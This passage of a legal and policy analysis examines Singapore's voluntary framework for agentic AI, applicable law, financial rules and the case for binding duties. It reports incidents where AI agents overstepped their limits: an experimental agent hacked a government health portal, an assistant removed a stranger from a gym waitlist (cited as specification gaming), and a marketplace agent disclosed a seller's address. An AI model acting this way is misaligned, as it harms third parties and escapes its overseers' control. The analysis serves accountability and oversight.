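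Evidence from medicine suggests that human checks on AI output are weakest where they are most needed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that non-specialists and junior trainees accept wrong output more often. A customer with a complicated claim is in a similar position, with little expertise and output that is hard to verify.

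The objection is weaker for trained employees, who can see more and know the subject. But they can only be responsible for checks they have the time, information and authority to do. If a specialist had ten minutes to check a 40-page draft, the manager who set that limit should be responsible for the errors she missed.

The shop could reasonably ask a customer to confirm her order number and the details of her claim, and do the remaining checks itself. It should also let the employee named as her contact overturn the agent's decisions, because finding a mistake doesn't help her if he can only repeat the agent's answer.

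## Voluntary status, existing law and the agent incidents of 2026

If the kitchenware shop gave its customers no human contact, it would be ignoring IMDA's advice but would face no penalty for that alone. The framework creates no offence, fine, licence condition or inspection regime. In February 2026 Cai Yinzhou, a member of Parliament, asked how the ministry would audit AI models for compliance with Singapore's model framework. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards were still developing.

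Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Singapore has no AI-specific legislation, apart from narrow measures such as a ban on digitally faked depictions of election candidates. A deployer's legal duties therefore come mostly from general laws that apply whether or not an AI agent caused the harm.

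### Laws that bind a deployer

The Personal Data Protection Act matters most for the shop. It requires an organisation to make reasonable security arrangements for the personal data it holds, including data that a supplier processes on its behalf. If the refund agent sent 600 customers' details to a stranger, the shop would have to notify the Personal Data Protection Commission, because a leak that affects 500 or more people is notifiable. It would have three days to do so after assessing the leak as notifiable. The commission can fine an organisation up to S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. Customers who suffer loss can also sue, and the Court of Appeal held in *Reed v Bellingham* (2022) that emotional distress can count as loss.

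The Cybersecurity Act binds far fewer deployers. Its main duties, such as reporting incidents and commissioning audits, fall on the owners of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services such as electricity and healthcare. According to Digital Watch's *Singapore to update cybersecurity standards and vendor obligations amid AI-enabled threats*, the government plans to review and update those duties. The duties would matter to a power company that connected an agent to its control systems, but not to the shop.

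Under contract law, if the shop's terms promise a refund for goods that arrive broken, the shop is in breach when its agent wrongly refuses a claim, however carefully it tested the agent. A contract can also make part of the framework binding. A supplier that promises its customer undeletable logs, which IMDA recommends, has a legal duty to keep them. The promise needs to be specific. Much of the framework tells organisations what to consider, so a court would have difficulty enforcing a clause that only commits the supplier to "follow the framework".

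Negligence, which is part of tort law, can cover people who have no contract with the deployer, such as a stranger whose address the agent reveals. The claimant has to show that the deployer owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the loss. If the deployer took reasonable care and the agent caused harm anyway, the claim fails. In May 2026 Cai asked about this gap and whether the ministry was considering strict liability, under which a deployer pays even if it did nothing wrong. MDDI (2026) answered that courts can apply existing tort and contract law, and that it would keep studying whether there are gaps in accountability.

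Employers that use agents to screen candidates will also have to comply with the Workplace Fairness Act, which MDDI (2026) described in July as upcoming.

### Quoine v B2C2

Under Singapore's Electronic Transactions Act, a contract is not invalid merely because automated systems formed it without any person reviewing it. *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Court of Appeal decided in February 2020, is the leading case on what happens when such a contract goes badly wrong.

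Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, its software stopped receiving prices from other markets because of an oversight in updating its systems. The exchange then began closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, buying the currency ether for them at whatever price was available. B2C2, a trading company, had programmed its software to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each whenever it lacked market data. The programmer had meant this price, about 250 times the market price, as a fail-safe. The exchange's software accepted the offers, and B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

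Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake. A Singapore court can undo a contract when one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. But programs had made these trades, and a program has no knowledge in the legal sense, so the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew that anyone who accepted that price would have to be mistaken, and whether he meant to take advantage of that mistake. They found that he did not, so the trades stood and Quoine was liable for cancelling them. One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

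The majority's test worked because the software was deterministic. It always gave the same output for the same input, so someone could trace every price to a programmer's choice. An agent built on a language model, however, may offer a price that nobody chose.

Suppose a shop's AI agent offers an angry customer a $400 mixer for $4 to calm her, and she accepts. If she knew the price was a mistake, the shop can probably escape the contract. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), the Court of Appeal refused to enforce orders for 1,606 laser printers that a website had listed at S$66 instead of S$3,854, because the buyers knew the price was an error. But if the customer's own shopping agent accepts the offer while she is asleep, no person on either side knows about the price when the contract is made, and no programmer had considered it.

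A court might then look at what the shop knew when it wrote the agent's instructions, or follow Mance and ask how a reasonable person would have reacted to the price. The majority's approach would probably favour the buyer, since it is hard to show that anyone on her side knew of a mistake. The shop would then bear the loss, which IMDA's view of accountability would also suggest. *Quoine* does not settle the point. A shop can avoid becoming the test case by having its software take every price from the catalogue, so that the agent can't invent one.

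### Whether the framework could define reasonable care

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia applied ordinary negligence law, without needing any special law on AI, to hold an airline liable after its website chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision does not bind Singapore's courts.

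In August 2026 Cai asked what standard of care applies to organisations that deploy agents that act without human review of each decision. MDDI (2026) referred him to the framework's advice on governance structures, human accountability and risk controls, but did not name a legal standard. Law firms have written mostly about regulators. In *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)* (2026), K&L Gates advises companies to prepare for regulatory scrutiny and strengthen their documentation. In *AI Regulation In Singapore And Hong Kong* (2026), Mayer Brown finds that Singapore and Hong Kong are developing concrete expectations about risk management, human accountability and operational safeguards while still relying on existing law.

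Those expectations could also matter in a negligence case, because judges often treat industry guidance as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what a careful company does. Suppose the refund agent reveals a customer's address to a stranger because the order tool lets it open anyone's order. The shop would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care, because the harm was foreseeable and potentially serious, and a public document had recommended least privilege since January. A programmer might have needed only a day to limit the tool to the logged-in customer's orders.

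The framework would help a claimant less with recommendations that require judgement. IMDA sets no number of test runs and no acceptable error rate, so a court would have to decide whether 300 runs were enough. IMDA's advice to deny actions when the approval system fails would also be weak evidence against a deployer whose agent caused harm in March 2026, because IMDA did not add that advice until May.

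Ministers' answers could also raise the standard. The framework gives irreversible actions as one example of where a deployer might require approval. In May, MDDI took a firmer line in a reply to the MP Sylvia Lim, saying that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. This would, if read literally, rule out the shop's plan to let the agent pay refunds of up to $100 by itself, because the shop can rarely recover a refund. A court probably wouldn't treat a parliamentary answer as a rule, but the shop should write down why it considers the capped refunds low-stakes and how the daily limit contains the loss.

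### Rules for banks and other financial institutions

Financial institutions face closer supervision. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issues several kinds of document, including binding notices and non-binding guidelines. Ignoring the guidelines is neither an offence nor grounds for a civil penalty, but how well an institution observes them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk. A bank that depends on its regulator's confidence therefore has a much stronger reason to follow MAS's guidelines than a shop has to follow IMDA's framework.

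In November 2025, MAS began consulting on draft guidelines for AI risk management, which covered generative AI and agents as well as older systems. The draft made boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risk and called for an up-to-date inventory of AI uses. Institutions were to rate each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it. They would then apply controls proportionate to that rating throughout the system's life, including human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management. The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2026) supported this approach and described the draft as turning broad principles into "practical supervisory expectations", but asked for changes to make it workable and consistent with rules elsewhere.

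MAS has since rolled out the guidelines and plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents, as the Business Times notes alongside Tan (2026), in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review*. MAS will therefore probably issue more guidance on agents. Its white paper on checking agents' payments as they happen, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, does not set binding rules either.

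Some of MAS's older rules do bind banks that use agents. Its notices on technology risk management limit unscheduled downtime of a critical system to four hours in any 12 months and require a bank to tell MAS within an hour of discovering a serious incident. If an agent deleted the records behind a bank's payment system, the bank would have to report it within an hour of discovering it, even if the agent had followed every recommendation in the guidelines.

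Healthcare also relies heavily on guidelines, which the Ministry of Health has updated. MDDI said in July that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators feedback for future policy.

### Four incidents and the safeguards that applied

Three incidents cited in October 2026 by IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, show how far the framework reaches. All three happened outside Singapore. A fourth incident, in Singapore, involved AI-written software rather than an agent.

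| Incident | Safeguard that fits | Who could have applied it | Does the framework address them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal | Containment, and monitoring that detects a breach sooner | OpenAI, during its own research | Only indirectly |
| An assistant removed someone from a gym waitlist | Approval before changing another person's booking | The assistant's supplier and its user | The supplier in part, the private user hardly at all |
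| Meta's agent revealed a seller's address | Withholding the address, and approval before arranging a visit | Meta | Yes, as a deployer |
| An AI-written script exposed customers' email addresses | A trial run, and rules for staff who use AI tools | The employer | In part, though the script was not an agent |

**The Medicare portal.** Chee reports that in June an experimental OpenAI agent gained access to non-public information in an Australian government system. AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026) adds that OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities weeks later. The Business Times called the incident the first known case of AI hacking a government network.

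Containment is the safeguard that fits best, because an experimental agent cannot break into an outside system it cannot reach. IMDA advises organisations to weigh the realism of a test against the risk of giving an agent real-world access too early. That advice is for organisations preparing to deploy an agent, and OpenAI was studying an unreleased one. OpenAI could still follow it, however, and a company can be both developer and deployer. The Australian agency had not deployed the agent, so it could only have relied on ordinary cybersecurity.

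IMDA recommends mechanisms for reporting an agent's failures, but it does not recommend that a company whose agent breaks into someone else's system tell the owner promptly. Criminal law may not help much either. The main offence under Singapore's Computer Misuse Act requires someone to knowingly cause a computer to seek unauthorised access, and a developer whose agent escapes may not have known or intended that it would.

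OpenAI's earlier breach of Hugging Face also came from testing. According to ASD (2026), a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, the company was benchmarking the maximum hacking ability of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon disclosed that their own agents had hacked other organisations, according to Chee. A framework for companies that deploy finished agents can do little about incidents like these, even if every company in Singapore follows it.

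In August, a notice by ASD (2026) recounted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked classes at an Australian gym further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. ASD uses the case to illustrate specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated goal through a loophole that its user did not intend.

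An approval checkpoint could have stopped the removal if the assistant's software had recognised that the booking belonged to someone else. IMDA's rule that an agent should have no more authority than its user also applies, because a gym member has no right to remove other members, but the gym's system did not enforce that limit. The most reliable fix was for the gym to let each customer's login change only that customer's bookings. IMDA's framework does not address the gym, because the gym had not deployed the assistant. ASD does address organisations with online services, advising them to scan their software for vulnerabilities and properly check who is using it.

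The person who lost the place in the gym class had no dealings with the agent or its supplier. If that was the only harm, suing would cost far more than the person could recover.

Chee reports that Meta's Muse agent gave a buyer the home address of a Facebook Marketplace seller in Canada and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. Of the three incidents, this one fits the framework best. Meta supplied the agent and used it on its own platform, which makes Meta a deployer in IMDA's terms. Meta could have withheld the address until the seller agreed to a visit, and required approval before the agent confirmed a time.

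Meta's own Agents Rule of Two leads to the same conclusion. The agent appears to have read a stranger's messages, had access to private data and communicated with an outsider, and the rule calls for human approval when an agent does all three. Meta wrote the rule to stop attacks, and nobody has reported one here, but the approval would have prevented this mistake too. If the seller had lived in Singapore, the Personal Data Protection Act might also have applied.

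An employee at Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore company that sells barbecued meat, used an AI-generated script to email customers. Tan Kiat How, Senior Minister of State for Digital Development and Information, told Parliament that the script exposed more than 95,000 customers' email addresses. He praised the initiative of employees who try such tools but said organisations need to know how staff use them and set suitable policies.

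The script did not plan or make decisions, so the framework does not strictly cover it. Some of IMDA's advice would still have helped, such as trying a new tool on a few low-risk cases first. Sending ten test emails to colleagues might have revealed the fault. The binding law applies more easily to this case than to the other three, because a Singapore company held the data and its own employee ran the script.

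### The government's response

The Medicare breach led at least three MPs to ask about the risks to Singapore. In written answers on 6 October, Josephine Teo said that no government agency had received a report of a cyberattack involving an unsupervised agent. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was studying stronger safeguards, but Teo did not announce a new rule or a date for one.

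Answering further questions the next day, Tan Kiat How said that existing rules, including those on risk management and incident reporting, apply to agents, and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them. Regulators already work with operators of critical infrastructure on voluntary and compulsory safeguards. The MP Alex Yam asked whether developers must promptly notify Singapore of incidents. Tan welcomed companies that take responsibility and said that incident reporting rules would remain under review. But he argued that Singapore "cannot just wait" for others to report that they are hacking it, because attackers can adapt public models and will not warn it.

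That is a good reason to invest in defence, but it doesn't answer Yam's question. A duty to notify might have given Australia several more weeks to investigate a breach by a company that was willing to admit it, even though it would not stop a criminal.

MDDI (2025) had already told Parliament in October 2025, in almost the same words, that it was reviewing how to adapt its frameworks to agents' greater autonomy. In the year between the two statements, the government published both versions of IMDA's framework, but the repetition suggests that it had made little progress on the question of binding rules. In May, Lim had asked what would trigger a change from a voluntary code to enforceable standards, and MDDI's reply named no trigger. Its July reply gave general criteria: how an organisation deploys the technology, what harm could result, and whether existing measures deal with that harm.

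On 6 November, Singapore's cybersecurity and digital agencies issued a joint advisory on personal agents. They warned that these agents can expose accounts or take unintended actions, and that users may be liable depending on the circumstances and the law, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026). The advisory covers people like the gym assistant's user, whom the framework for organisations largely leaves out. Singapore also plans to promote international standards and common testing tools for agents when it chairs the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 2027, AsiaOne reported on 4 November.

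### Uptake and what the case studies show

Deployers do not register with IMDA or report whether they follow the framework, so there is no count of how many do. More than 60 companies commented on version 1.0. They and the other contributors named in version 1.5 range from large companies such as Google, Microsoft and Mastercard to small start-ups. Their participation shows interest among companies that already think about AI governance, but it is weak evidence about small businesses that rent an agent for $200 a month and have never heard of IMDA's advice.

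The fifteen case studies do not measure uptake. IMDA invites organisations to submit "practical examples of responsible deployment", so a company whose agent had caused a serious loss would have little reason to submit one. Several contributors also sell the products they describe. One of the fifteen, on OpenClaw, is IMDA's own guidance.

The cases are good evidence that companies can put many of the safeguards into practice. Dayos sorted its tickets by risk, and GovTech withheld MCP servers from its coding assistants until it had a way to control them. Some cases describe faults. During development, Cyber Sierra's agent gave inaccurate answers when it relied on expired documents, and testers led a computer-use agent to arbitrary web addresses. But none of the fifteen cases gives the rate of errors or incidents in live use, or compares similar agents with and without a safeguard.

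Even a perfect record would be weak evidence with so few cases. If all 14 organisations other than IMDA had gone a year without a serious incident, the rule of thumb used for the refund agent would only put the yearly share of deployers with an incident below about 21% (3/14), and only if the 14 were a random sample.

Outside checks would make such accounts more convincing. Teo said in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* that claiming a system is safe is different from having someone else attest to it. The testing Starter Kit and accredited testers may eventually produce that kind of evidence. IMDA could also survey a random sample of deployers, asking which safeguards they use and how many incidents they have had. Firms with better monitoring would find more incidents, so the survey would need to ask about monitoring too.

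### Voluntary guidance or binding rules

The government's best argument for voluntary guidance is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. In July, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood* (Young, 2026) reported Teo's view that the errors and risks of agents are "not completely well understood", so the government has to learn from its partners' experience. Guidance is also quick to revise. IMDA published a substantially expanded version in four months, whereas the EU took more than three years to get its AI Act from proposal to law. Companies may also share problems more openly with an agency that isn't going to fine them.

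The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems, while Singapore's IMDA recommends much the same measures without a penalty. Under Article 14 of the Act, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, staying aware of automation bias, and overriding or stopping them. Under Article 26, deployers must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A company using X0PA's recruitment agents in the EU would face these duties because hiring is on the Act's high-risk list.

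It is too early to know whether those duties work. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Requiring companies to appoint a competent overseer also doesn't ensure that the overseer notices mistakes. In Anthropic's test, paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and a law can't easily change that. The high-risk list is also narrow, and would probably not cover the shop's refund agent, the gym assistant or Meta's marketplace agent.

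Binding rules can be justified without copying the EU's. Cai has asked whether requirements will become mandatory for high-consequence deployments, and Lim has questioned how the public can rely on human accountability when companies don't have to disclose that they use an agent. Their questions point to two weaknesses of voluntary guidance. The careless companies that cause much of the harm are less likely than careful ones to follow it, and much of that harm falls on people who had no say in the decision to use an agent.

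The second weakness can lead the shop to forgo a worthwhile safeguard. Suppose the safeguard costs $300 a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of a leak that would do $50,000 of harm to customers. It prevents $500 of expected harm a year. But if victims seldom trace leaks to their source, and the shop expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm, the safeguard saves the shop just $100 a year. A shop that considers only its own costs will do without it. A binding rule would correct this, as would liability that made the shop pay for all the harm.

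Uncertainty about how to design a good agent is a strong reason not to fix every safeguard in law, but a much weaker reason to leave everything voluntary, because some duties don't depend on the design. A company that learns its agent has broken into someone else's system can tell that system's owner before anyone agrees on the right number of checkpoints or test runs. Singapore already requires prompt notice of serious data leaks, and MAS requires banks to report serious incidents within an hour. A similar duty to report agent incidents would be a sensible first rule, although Singapore would find it harder to enforce against a developer abroad.
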